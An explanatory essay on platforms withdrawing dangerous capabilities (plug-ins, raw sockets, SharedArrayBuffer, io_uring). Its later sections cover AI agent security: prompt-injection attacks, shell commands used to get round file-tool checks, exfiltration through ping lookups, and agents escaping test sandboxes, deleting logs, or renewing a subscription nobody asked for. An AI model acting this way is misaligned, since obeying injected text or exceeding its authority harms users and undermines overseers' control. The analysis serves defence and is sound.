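A plug-in is a program that a browser loads to handle content it can't handle itself, which in the 1990s included video. Microsoft introduced one kind, ActiveX controls, in 1996. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) explains that a website could supply a control for the user to install, and Internet Explorer would run it inside its own process. The control could therefore do almost anything the user could, and so could an attacker who found a bug in it. Other browsers used NPAPI, a Netscape interface with much the same weakness.

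In September 2013, Google announced that Chrome would drop NPAPI, probably before the end of 2014. NPAPI had become "a leading cause of hangs, crashes, security incidents, and code complexity", according to Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013). Google thought the web was ready because mobile devices did not support NPAPI and there were only six plug-ins that more than 5% of Chrome's users had used in the previous month.

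Chrome took two years to remove NPAPI. It began by blocking all but the most popular plug-ins, though users could still allow others on particular sites. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) set out the remaining steps. Chrome would block every plug-in by default in January 2015, switch NPAPI off in April with an override for companies and advanced users, and remove the override in September. Schuh also reported that plug-in use had fallen unevenly. Between September 2013 and October 2014, the share of users who launched the Google Earth plug-in in a month fell from 9.1% to 0.1%. For Silverlight, Microsoft's plug-in for video and other media, it fell only from 15% to 11%.

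Chrome dropped NPAPI support on Linux first, in April 2014. In the mailing-list thread *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, a user in Mexico complained that taxpayers would have to use Internet Explorer and Windows to meet their tax obligations. The user said goodbye to Chrome and thought Google should have waited for a good alternative or built one. Google had suggested several alternatives, but it later phased out two of them, Native Client and Chrome Apps, so developers who had chosen either had to move again.

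Flash, Adobe's plug-in for animation, games and video, lasted longer. Chrome came with its own sandboxed version, which did not use NPAPI. Even so, eWeek's *Google to Phase Out Flash Player Support in Chrome* cited a count of nearly 800 vulnerabilities in Flash since December 2005, including 314 in 2015 alone. More than eight in ten could let an attacker run code.

Google began phasing Flash out of Chrome with the uses that people were least likely to miss. More than 90% of Flash on the web ran in the background for tasks such as counting visitors, according to Google's *Flash and Chrome*. Chrome began blocking this kind in September 2016. That December, it started asking users for permission before running Flash on sites that had no alternative. Google used this gate to help remove a capability, whereas Mozilla later used one to add Web Serial to Firefox.

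In July 2017, Adobe announced that it would stop distributing Flash at the end of 2020, a plan it had made with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, according to Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*. The web's own standards could already do most of what Flash did. The share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day had fallen from 80% in 2014 to 17% by the time of the announcement, according to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*. By early 2018 it was below 8%, according to Fudzilla's *Flash gets old and runs out of steam* (2018). Chrome's restrictions probably helped, but websites also had their own reason to switch, since the new standards worked on phones.

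People who had made things in Flash or still enjoyed them lost the most. *Adobe Discontinuing Flash in 2020* (2017), a post on a personal blog, pointed out that a video can preserve a simple animation but not a game. Volunteers have since written Ruffle, an emulator that runs many of the old files.

Microsoft still hasn't removed ActiveX completely. It left ActiveX out of its new browser, Edge, in 2015, but kept it in Internet Explorer for people and companies that depended on it. Word, Excel and other Office programs also supported ActiveX until Microsoft switched it off by default, first in Office 2024 and then, in April 2025, in Microsoft 365, as TechRepublic reported. Users can turn it back on, and a Microsoft engineer's statement on an IBM support page gives no date for removing it. Microsoft warns that attackers try to talk users into enabling ActiveX, and that the setting applies to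 every file a user opens, not just the one they wanted to use.

### Raw sockets in Windows XP

When a program sends data over the internet, the operating system normally builds the packets and marks them with the computer's real address. A raw socket lets the program build its own packets, including ones with a false address. Engineers use raw sockets to test networks, and attackers can use them to hide the source of a flood of traffic.

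Older versions of Windows for home users did not fully support raw sockets. Steve Gibson, who wrote security software, thought the internet was lucky that they didn't. In May 2001, someone used 474 hijacked Windows PCs to flood his company's website with traffic, knocking it offline for 17 hours. Gibson wrote in *The Strange Tale of the Attacks Against GRC.COM* that once he reached a competent engineer at his internet provider, they stopped the flood in two minutes. The PCs could only send kinds of packets that his website could temporarily do without, so the provider blocked those kinds. But Windows XP, due out that autumn, would fully support raw sockets, which would let hijacked PCs forge their addresses and imitate the start of an ordinary visit to a website. Gibson predicted "an escalation of Internet terrorism" unless Microsoft removed that support.

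Microsoft rejected this. According to eWeek's *Windows XP* (2001), the company pointed out that Linux, Mac OS and Windows 2000 already had raw sockets, and that attackers had managed without them. The attack on Gibson's own website, for example, had not used them. Gibson replied that far more consumers would use XP, and that he was concerned about how hard the attacks would be to stop rather than how easy they would be to start. Others thought he was blaming the wrong people. Mayers (2001), in *GRC.com attack and TCP stacks*, argued that internet providers should be checking for false addresses before packets left their networks.

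Windows XP, released in October 2001, supported raw sockets. Only administrators could use them, as *NMAP is broken under XP SP2* (2004) notes, but home users commonly ran all their programs from an administrator account. Malware on such a computer got access to raw sockets along with the rest of the user's ambient authority.

In August 2004, Microsoft reversed its position and restricted raw sockets in Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP. Programs could no longer use them to send TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. They could still send UDP, a simpler protocol, but Windows dropped any packet with a false sender address. Andersen and Abella (2004) wrote in *Part 2* that the change would limit the ability of malicious code to flood websites and forge addresses, and that very few Windows programs used raw sockets.

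One program that did was Nmap, which many network administrators use to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Its author, who goes by Fyodor, was furious. In *Windows XP SP2 incompatible with Nmap*, Fyodor (2004) quoted Microsoft as telling a user that the only people using the function on XP were "people writing attack tools". Yet Microsoft recommended Nmap on some of its own web pages.

Two volunteers sent Fyodor a fix within 24 hours. The new version of Nmap put its packets directly into Ethernet frames, at a lower network layer that Microsoft had not restricted. In *Windows XP SP2*, Fyodor (2004) argued that attackers could do the same within minutes, or just use Linux. Honest users on dial-up or any other non-Ethernet connection could not use the fix.

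That November, *Flaws in SP2 security features, part II* (Schmidt, 2004) reported a bug that made the restriction "close to useless". Microsoft fixed it in April 2005 as part of a critical security patch. *Microsoft Tightens the Noose on Raw Sockets* (Fyodor, 2005) complained that this forced users to choose between keeping raw sockets and protecting themselves against serious vulnerabilities. It also noted that raw sockets still worked in Windows Server 2003, which cost $1,019, while customers had paid $299.99 for a copy of XP that used to have them. According to daria42's Slashdot summary, *Microsoft States Full TCP/IP Too Dangerous*, Microsoft replied that full support in XP would make attacks "entirely too trivial", which was close to what Gibson had told the company four years earlier. Microsoft kept restrictions on raw sockets in Windows Vista and Windows 7.

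It is unclear whether any of this reduced attacks. In *The Spoofer Project* (Beverly and Bauer, 2005), volunteers ran a program that tried to send packets with false addresses. Service Pack 2 stopped it in 122 of the 216 reports from Windows computers, so the restriction worked against a program that didn't try to get around it. Beverly and Bauer expected the restriction to reduce forged packets from hijacked PCs. But about a quarter of the networks they tested let forged packets out, and an attacker needs only some networks that do.

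Eight years later, Beverly, Koga and claffy (2013), in *Initial Longitudinal Analysis of IP Source Spoofing Capability on the Internet*, again estimated that about 25% of networks allowed forged addresses, and found no clear trend over the period. They also mention an attack that year on Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, which used forged addresses and exceeded 300 gigabits per second. Their data come from volunteers and measure what networks allow, not how many attacks take place. Attacks from Windows PCs might have been worse without the restriction. But Mayers seems to have been right that the larger problem lay with internet providers, which Microsoft could not fix by changing Windows.

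### SharedArrayBuffer and the Spectre flaw

A web page can run several scripts at once, each in its own thread. Normally these threads pass each other copies of data. SharedArrayBuffer lets them work on the same memory instead, which is much faster for demanding programs such as games and video editors. The main browsers added it in 2017.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched along the way stays in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker's script can make the processor fetch an item whose location depends on a secret, such as one character of a password. The script then times a read of each possible item. The fastest one to load was already in the cache, which reveals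 the character.

The script needs a clock that can measure timing differences of far less than a millionth of a second. Browser makers made their built-in clocks less precise, but a page could make its own with SharedArrayBuffer, a use no browser maker had intended. One thread would keep adding one to a number in the shared memory, and another would check the number before and after each read.

All the main browser makers switched off SharedArrayBuffer within days of the disclosure. The feature was only a few months old, so few websites depended on it, and those that did had to go back to copying data between threads.

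Restoring it took much longer. Google turned it back on in desktop Chrome later in 2018, after Chrome had begun keeping different sites in separate processes, which left fewer secrets for a malicious page to read. Firefox followed in 2020 and Safari in 2021, but only for pages that isolate themselves, and desktop Chrome adopted the same condition in 2021. To meet it, a page must cut its direct connections to other sites' windows and load other sites' material only if those sites have agreed. The browser can then run the page in a process that contains nothing the page shouldn't read.

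The user never sees this gate, which makes sense here because hardly anyone could answer a prompt about the timing of a processor's cache. The burden falls on websites that rely on advertisements, maps or videos from other companies, since they can't use SharedArrayBuffer until those companies opt in as well.

### io_uring on Google's systems

Linux programs normally make a separate request to the kernel each time they read or write data. In 2019, Linux added io_uring, which lets a program put many requests in a queue it shares with the kernel. This saves time on busy servers, but io_uring also added a large amount of new kernel code that any program could call.

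Google pays researchers to break into test systems that run the Linux kernel. In June 2023, *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reported that 60% of the submissions over the previous year had used io_uring. Google had paid about $1 million for those submissions, out of $1.8 million since the programme began. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences had used io_uring.

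The 60% figure doesn't measure attacks on real users, and researchers looking for a reward tend to concentrate on new code once somebody has found bugs in it. Still, Google concluded that io_uring was safe only for "trusted components". It had switched io_uring off in ChromeOS and on its own production servers, and a filter on Android kept apps from reaching it. Google was also considering switching it off by default in one of its cloud services.

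On Android, this blocks apps from using io_uring, but some other software on the phone can still use it. In July 2023, someone on the mailing list asked about a new attack that used an io_uring bug to take over a Pixel 7. Koczka thought that a malicious app could not use the bug without first taking over one of Android's own components. Google also planned to restrict this route by limiting io_uring to two system processes.

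Linux itself still includes io_uring, and since version 6.6 administrators have been able to turn it off with a setting. The rules of Google's exploit contest describe a test system with a newer kernel and io_uring disabled, so the company evidently did not reverse its decision right away.

### Why some withdrawals were quick

| Capability | Offered from | Taken back | How long the withdrawal took | Who lost |
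| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser plug-ins | Mid-1990s | 2013–2020 | Two years for NPAPI in Chrome, and over three for Flash after Adobe's announcement | People who made or used plug-in content |
| Raw sockets in Windows XP | 2001 | 2004 | One update, and another eight months later to close a loophole | Users of network testing tools |
| SharedArrayBuffer | 2017 | 2018 | Days, though browsers later restored it with conditions | Websites that needed fast shared memory |
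| io_uring in Google's products | 2019 | 2023 | Mostly complete when Google announced it | Programs that could have run faster |

The slow withdrawal, that of Flash, affected the most people. In 2014, four-fifths of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash every day, while few programs or websites needed any of the other three capabilities. Danger alone doesn't explain why some withdrawals were faster than others, since Flash had hundreds of known flaws and browser makers switched off SharedArrayBuffer mainly as a precaution.

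A replacement makes it possible to remove a popular capability because people lose less, but it does not make the removal quick. Flash had a good replacement by 2017, yet websites still needed time to rebuild their pages, and nobody was going to rebuild abandoned games. Microsoft was able to restrict raw sockets in one update, without offering a replacement, because the change upset few people.

A dramatic failure can speed up the removal of a capability, as Spectre did. But such a failure doesn't seem to be enough when many products depend on the capability. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024, and more than two years later security companies could still run drivers in the kernel.

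Taking back a capability is also easier when one company can act alone. Microsoft controlled Windows, and Google controlled the products in which it restricted io_uring. A browser maker that dropped Flash early would have lost some users to a rival that still supported it, as the Mexican taxpayer's departure from Chrome suggests, so it made sense for browser makers to agree on a date. SharedArrayBuffer was also in several companies' browsers, but each company had good reason to act immediately, because leaving it on endangered its own users and switching it off broke very little.

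These are only four cases, and in all of them the platform maker went through with the withdrawal. Google backed down over accessibility services in 2017, but that case fits the same pattern, since many popular apps used the interface and some had no good alternative.

### Refusing early or removing late

Platform makers can avoid most of these problems by refusing a dangerous capability before anyone depends on it. Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, so it never had to patch Flash vulnerabilities there, and no iPhone Flash games broke in 2020. An early refusal is also easier to undo. When Mozilla accepted Web Serial after years of keeping it out of Firefox, no existing website stopped working.

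But refusing a capability early also has drawbacks. iPhone users spent years unable to watch some videos or play many games on the web. These drawbacks are harder to see because people who never had a program may not know what they are missing, while people who lose one they use will complain, as Nmap's users did.

Plug-ins are the best example of what users might have lost if browser makers had refused a capability. When Chromium Blog announced the removal of NPAPI plug-ins, it acknowledged that they had first brought web video and audio to a large audience. Adobe made a similar point about Flash, whose functions browser makers later built into browsers. If browser makers had refused all plug-ins in 1996, they might have developed standards for video sooner, or people might have installed a separate program for each video site, with even fewer limits on what it could do. Nobody can know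 which, but a rule against anything dangerous would have excluded plug-ins and their benefits.

One compromise is to limit a new capability at first, so that people don't come to depend on it too soon. When Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, it also said it would keep experimental functions behind a switch until they were stable, and it proposed that browser makers run trials of new functions. Chrome now runs such trials, called origin trials, in which a website registers to use a function for a limited time. Google also caps each function's total use during a trial at about 0.5% of the pages that Chrome loads, so it can still drop the function without breaking much of the web.

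A trial would probably have exposed some of ActiveX's problems, because it was clear from the start that the controls ran with the user's full permissions. It would not have helped with SharedArrayBuffer, which became dangerous only when researchers discovered a processor flaw that browser makers had not known about.

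## Do the reasons for refusing apps carry over to AI agents?

Platform makers designed their refusals for apps and web pages, whose behaviour comes from their code. An app requests particular functions from the platform and has an identity separate from the user's. When the platform refuses a request, the app does whatever its developer planned for that case. None of this is quite true of an AI agent. The differences mostly strengthen the reasons for withholding capabilities, but they also make it harder to tell which capabilities an agent has.

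### Behaviour that depends on reading

A reviewer who examines an app's code can see most of what the app will do. Android's permissions also rely on knowing in advance what an app will do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, so the developer can choose its permissions from Android's list. With an agent, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The user describes a task in ordinary language and may change it partway through, so nobody can list all the necessary permissions beforehand.

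Even detailed instructions don't determine what an agent will do. Many agents can load skills, which are written guides to particular kinds of task. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. A store could check a skill for hidden malware, but its reviewers wouldn't know exactly which actions they were approving.

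An agent's choice of plan also affects how much access it needs. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) imagine an assistant preparing a report from company records. It could process the approved records locally, or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require all the permissions requested for it, but the first does the job with less access. An app's developer makes such choices once, where a reviewer can see them, while an agent makes them on every run. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to cover the choice of plan as well as the permissions.

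Much of an agent's value comes from this flexibility. Someone may want an agent to read the manual for an unfamiliar service and follow its steps. Prompt injection exploits the same ability, so a blanket rule against following instructions in documents would also prevent useful work.

### Shells and screens

A platform can withhold location from apps by leaving out the location function, because an app has few other ways to find out where the phone is. Leaving out a function does less to restrict an agent with a shell, because the agent can run any program on the computer and write a new one if no installed program does the job.

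Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Ring-0 by Default* that an agent can use a shell to get around restrictions on its other tools. They tested three command-line programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell, because the check applied only to the file tool. The experiments show that this boundary can fail, but they don't measure how often an attacker would get past it, and the products may have changed since.

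Checking shell commands one by one is hard too. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up that computer's name, and an attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* used the lookup to send out secret keys.

Screen control is similarly broad. An agent that can see the screen, move the pointer and type can use any open app and any account the user has logged in to. The apps can't easily tell its clicks from the user's, which is the problem Google had with Android's accessibility interface. Screen control can also bypass a permission required elsewhere, as ChatGPT's remote browser did with Gmail in Michael and Roesner's tests.

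Once an agent has access to a shell or the screen, its list of tools is a poor guide to what it can do. That depends more on the sandbox, the network connection, the user's accounts and any passwords it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls at higher levels.

### Acting as the user

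Android grants permissions to each app separately, so a game does not get the user's contacts just because a messaging app has them. An agent, however, usually works with its user's accounts and files. According to Li and colleagues, a user's request, a tool's result, a file and a downloaded skill can all lead the agent to act with the user's full authority.

Hardy's compiler had authority from only two sources and still became a confused deputy, while an agent may act on text from hundreds of sources. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a summary to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, but a document the agent reads contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The model receives both as text, although the directory fills in a detail of what the user allowed and the instruction would extend that permission to Bob.

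The mail service may not catch the mistake. If the system turns the user's permission into a credential for sending any mail, the service will accept a message to Bob because the credential is valid.

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an agent processing invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It may try to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount might be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask somebody, and a conventional program would stop because no rule covered the case.

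### Looking for another route

App developers look for ways around refusals, which is why Google's store rules forbid developers who are refused access to text messages from getting them another way. But developers look for these workarounds before release, so a reviewer has a chance to find them in the code. An agent can look for a workaround while it is working on the user's computer.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI security, describes a November 2025 demonstration involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page contained hidden instructions for the tool's agent to provide secret keys. The agent's file tools blocked access to the file containing the keys, but the agent worked out that a shell command might open it.

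Agents have also done this without an attacker. During OpenAI's own tests, with some safeguards turned off, agents got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this happened because OpenAI had blocked direct connections but left a service that could connect on the agents' behalf. Some people conclude from such incidents that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable agent. A gap in one sandbox doesn't prove that, though small gaps matter more when the software inside keeps looking for them.

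An agent that keeps trying can cause harm even when none of its requests has been refused. Zhou and Zhang note that after a request times out, an agent may change the details, split the request or switch tools. A shop that checks for duplicate orders might not recognise the second attempt, and the user could buy the same thing twice.

### Three tools that are fairly harmless alone

Reviewing apps one at a time works reasonably well because a phone's sandbox keeps them apart. An agent's tools usually lack this separation. What one tool returns can influence how the agent uses the next, so the danger often comes from a combination of tools.

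*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the best-known dangerous combination of capabilities. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An assistant has all three if one of its tools reads the user's mail, another fetches web pages, and a third sends messages.

| Tools | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | What an attacker could do |
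| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail reader | Yes | Yes | No | Distort a summary |
| Web fetcher | No | Yes | Yes | Distort an answer |
| Sender | No | No | Yes | Nothing, without a way to reach the agent |
| Web fetcher and sender | No | Yes | Yes | Make the agent send spam |
| Mail reader and sender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal mail |
| Mail reader and web fetcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal mail |

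The mail reader supplies two of the three ingredients, because anyone can send the user an email. An attacker might write one telling the agent to forward any password-reset messages, and an agent that also has a tool for sending email can comply. Both tools work as their makers intended. Removing the sending tool doesn't help if the web fetcher remains, because the agent can put the stolen text into a web address on the attacker's site and request that page.

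Meta turned this idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision. The third is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers a hostile email that tricks an agent into deleting files.

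Meta suggests three ways to make a mail assistant comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real mail, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. Having a person check drafts keeps the assistant most useful, but it depends on that person paying attention. In Anthropic's test, people who reviewed an agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones.

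An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses a company's internal systems. Meta warns that the rule isn't sufficient by itself. An agent with only the web fetcher and the sender satisfies the rule but could still send spam.

### Why reviewing each tool is not enough

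Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 triples. A reviewer who approves each tool separately has looked at 10 of the 175 sets of one to three tools, or about 6%. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

Most of these sets are harmless, and a reviewer can use the trifecta to avoid checking each one. The reviewer records which of the three properties each tool has, which takes 30 yes-or-no answers for ten tools, and then checks whether the agent's tools have all three between them.

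The shortcut fails if an answer is wrong, and some tools have properties that are easy to miss. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Even these emails could leak data, because they could include images from an outside website that loaded when the user opened the message. Tools can also gain new properties in an update.

A single tool can even have all three properties. Willison describes one for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that could read anyone's public posts, access private projects and publish changes. He worries most about users who connect tools from different makers. Each maker can fix dangerous combinations in its own product, but perhaps nobody has reviewed the user's particular set.

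The trifecta also covers only one kind of danger. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with a limit of one item. Each buys one, so the user gets two items even though both agents stayed within their limits.

### What agents offer that apps did not

The case for permanent refusals is weaker for agents than for apps, mainly because a developer can give an agent a new, narrow set of tools for each task. An app may keep its permissions for months, whatever the user is doing with it. An agent can summarise mail without a tool for sending it, or book a train without access to old mail. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting an agent explore with limited access, look for a plan that stays within those limits, and ask for more access only if it finds no such plan.

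This approach withholds tools to prevent a dangerous combination, but never permanently. Current products only partly work this way. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions of Claude Cowork started without earlier folder permissions, but old sessions kept theirs, and the app offered no way to revoke them. Tasks also tend to grow. Someone who asks for a summary of their mail may then ask for a reply, so the agent needs to be able to send mail just after it has read untrusted messages.

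Agents can also explain their requests. An ordinary permission prompt names a capability, but an agent can write that it needs last year's invoices to find a supplier's address. Such explanations help users catch honest mistakes, but they are less useful against prompt injection because the model writing them may be following an attacker's instructions. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude about the email draft it had created without approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Facts that the runtime can check, such as the recipient's address, give users a better basis for a decision.

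Most agents leave a detailed log of their tool calls and results, which users rarely get from an app. But investigators can rely on the log only if the agent can't change it. Pirch and colleagues got three of the four agents they tested to delete log contents. Li and colleagues added a forged entry to a saved session, and all three programming agents they tested loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed. Developers could fix this by storing logs where the agent can't write, but a log still can't undo an action such as sending an email.

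The models are also getting harder to trick. Willison reports an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which testers made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models with automatic review switched on. None succeeded. The evaluation covered product versions available in July 2026. This is strong evidence about the attacks they tried, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about 6% of the time. Real attackers can also keep trying new methods. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that automatic review could stop a malicious software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions run a program that steals data.

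If such results hold up, prompt injection will become a weaker reason to withhold tools. But the results don't address agents like the invoice agent, which exceeds its task without anyone tricking it.

### Which operating-system protections transfer

Sandboxing carries over well to AI agents. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Of the five attacks that a sandbox should stop, Nanobot blocked all five with its optional sandbox on, and IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each. But all four agents sent unsolicited messages to another person when an attacker asked them to. Pirch and colleagues think filters on outgoing communication also carry over readily, but other defenses, such as the separation between programs, need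 adapting.

Many other protections have no equivalent in agents yet. Li and colleagues examined 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found a close match for only 11 and no counterpart for 65, including limits on memory use and logs that a program can't alter. Another 26 existed in a weaker form, because they depended on the model following an instruction or on a check that can be bypassed. Most of these judgements came from documentation and analysis, but when the researchers tested 25 mechanisms, they changed only two verdicts. The counts give every mechanism equal weight, so they don't measure how dangerous agents are.

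Developers could fix some of these gaps with ordinary engineering. Others are harder to fix because the original protection relies on something agents lack. For example, an iPhone's processor can refuse to run anything in memory that the system has marked as data, but nobody has found a reliable way to mark text so that a language model will never follow it as an instruction.

It is also unclear where to put the checks. Surapani and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A check close to the model has more information about the task, while one close to the file or service can block access more firmly but has less information about why the agent requested it. They recommend using several layers of checks.

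Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, agree that the older principles still stop many attacks. But a proof of security has to start from an assumption. In cryptography, one such assumption is that factoring large numbers is difficult. They think it is unclear what the equivalent would be for agents.

Rules that depend on meaning are especially hard to enforce. A user may want an agent never to share sensitive data, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that what counts as sensitive depends on the context, and formal rules can't fully capture that. Withholding a tool or a connection avoids this difficulty but also blocks harmless uses. An agent with no route to the internet can't send out a medical record, even if nobody has labelled it sensitive, and it can't look up a train time either.

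## Which tools have makers withheld from AI agents so far?

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent could click and type on websites for the user, including those where the user was logged in, but it could not download a file, install a browser extension or open anything on the user's disk. Less than ten months later, OpenAI closed Atlas and directed its users to an app whose agent can download files.

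Most of the refusals by browser and operating system makers affected other companies' software, and those companies often complained. OpenAI, however, was restricting its own product, so no outside developer lost anything. But it had to sell a less useful agent than it could have built, and a competitor could offer the missing function at any time.

### What makers mean by "cannot"

Makers describe the limits on their agents in similar words even when the limits work very differently. Some are built into the software around the model, some require the user's confirmation, and some rely on training the model to refuse. Only the first kind withholds a capability in the strict sense.

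Before Atlas, OpenAI offered an agent in ChatGPT that relied on training for some of its most important limits. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained the agent to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as online purchases. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse, for the time being, high-risk tasks like banking.

It is often hard to tell from the documentation which kind of limit a maker has used. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser extension that lets the Claude model operate websites, lists actions that Claude is prohibited from taking whatever permissions the user has given. These include making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting files or emails, and modifying system files. The list also includes giving investment advice and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Software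 can't simply switch off these last two, because they concern what the model writes and how it interprets what it reads. At least part of the list must therefore depend on the model's training or on another model that checks its actions.

The extension also has a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude acts without asking and nothing checks its actions automatically. The prohibitions still apply in this mode, but presumably many of them depend on Claude alone. A user who reads that Claude is prohibited from emptying the trash can't tell whether the extension would block an attempt.

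### What happened to the limits of Atlas

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) explained the agent's limits only in general terms, saying that access to logged-in sites and browsing history created new risks. Each limit would, however, have made a successful prompt injection less harmful. An attacker who controlled the agent could not use it to put malware on the computer, install an extension that reads every page, or search the disk for tax returns.

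OpenAI let the agent use sites where the user was logged in, which was much of the product's purpose. On some sensitive sites, such as banking sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts. OpenAI said it had spent thousands of hours testing the agent against attacks, but warned that its safeguards would not stop all of them.

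The limits lasted for all or nearly all of the time Atlas was available. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still listed them in almost the same words as at launch. OpenAI planned to announce the browser's closure on 9 July, and Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes Atlas's replacement, a browser inside the new ChatGPT desktop app.

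| Action by the agent | Atlas | The built-in browser that replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading files | Not possible | Possible, and the agent may ask before saving |
| Installing extensions | Not possible | The browser supports extensions, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent can install them |
| Running code in the browser | Not possible | Not stated |
| Reaching other apps and files | Not possible | Not stated for the browser, but the same app includes Codex, OpenAI's programming agent |
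| Using sites where the user is logged in | Possible | Possible once the user signs in |
| Acting on a bank's site while the user is away | The agent paused | Not stated |

The limit on downloads is the only one that OpenAI clearly removed. The agent in Atlas could already use logged-in sites, so account login does not seem to be another reversal, even though OpenAI advertised it as an improvement. The limits that OpenAI no longer mentions may still apply, or it may have dropped them.

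The limit on files matters less now, even if the browser still has it. Atlas was a separate product with no other tools. The new app puts the browser alongside an agent that works on files and runs code, and a user can open the browser from a Codex chat. OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension that lets the agent use the user's Chrome profile, including its open tabs, extensions and logged-in accounts.

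The new browser requires the user's approval before ChatGPT uses a website for the first time, unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting.

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explained the change as a way to support "a more capable browser experience" and listed downloads among the improvements. The notice doesn't mention the risks that had justified the limit nine months earlier, or claim that downloads were now safe enough because OpenAI's models had become harder to trick.

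### Which sites Claude may visit

Anthropic began testing its browser extension in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers. It wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it had blocked Claude from sites in high-risk categories such as financial services, adult content and pirated content. Its caution was based on 123 test cases, in which prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

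By late November 2026, the extension was available on every paid plan, and Anthropic had apparently relaxed one of the three blocks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude cannot open adult sites or known pirate sites, but it asks for permission before opening financial ones. Yet in early December, *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. The troubleshooting page is probably out of date, since the safety page treats financial sites separately from the blocked ones, but users cannot easily tell.

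Anthropic doesn't explain on these pages why it relaxed the block, but better defences are one possible reason. It now reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal testing with Claude Opus 4.8. That is far lower than the 2025 figure, but the tests differ, so the two figures don't show exactly how much the defences have improved.

Anthropic has also loosened the user's control. During the pilot, users could let Claude work without asking as an experimental option. In the newer version of the side panel, Claude works without asking about each step by default, while an automatic check reviews every action and blocks those that look unsafe.

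Anthropic seems to have become stricter about purchases. Claude asked before buying anything in the 2025 pilot, but the current permissions guide prohibits purchases altogether. The documentation isn't entirely consistent, because the safety page states that users are responsible for any purchases Claude makes.

To block categories of sites, Anthropic also has to know which sites belong in them. It says it is unlikely to have found them all and asks users to report omissions. Chrome's blocklist for USB devices has the same weakness. Anthropic uses a safer default for organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. For these organisations, the extension is off until an account owner turns it on, and even then Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

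### Passwords and card numbers

Makers have found it easier to withhold secrets, such as passwords, from an agent than to withhold the actions those secrets allow. If a user connects the password manager 1Password to Claude, 1Password fills in the login form itself, and the password never enters the text that the model reads. Google's agent in Chrome never receives stored passwords either, and Chrome limits which origins the agent can reach.

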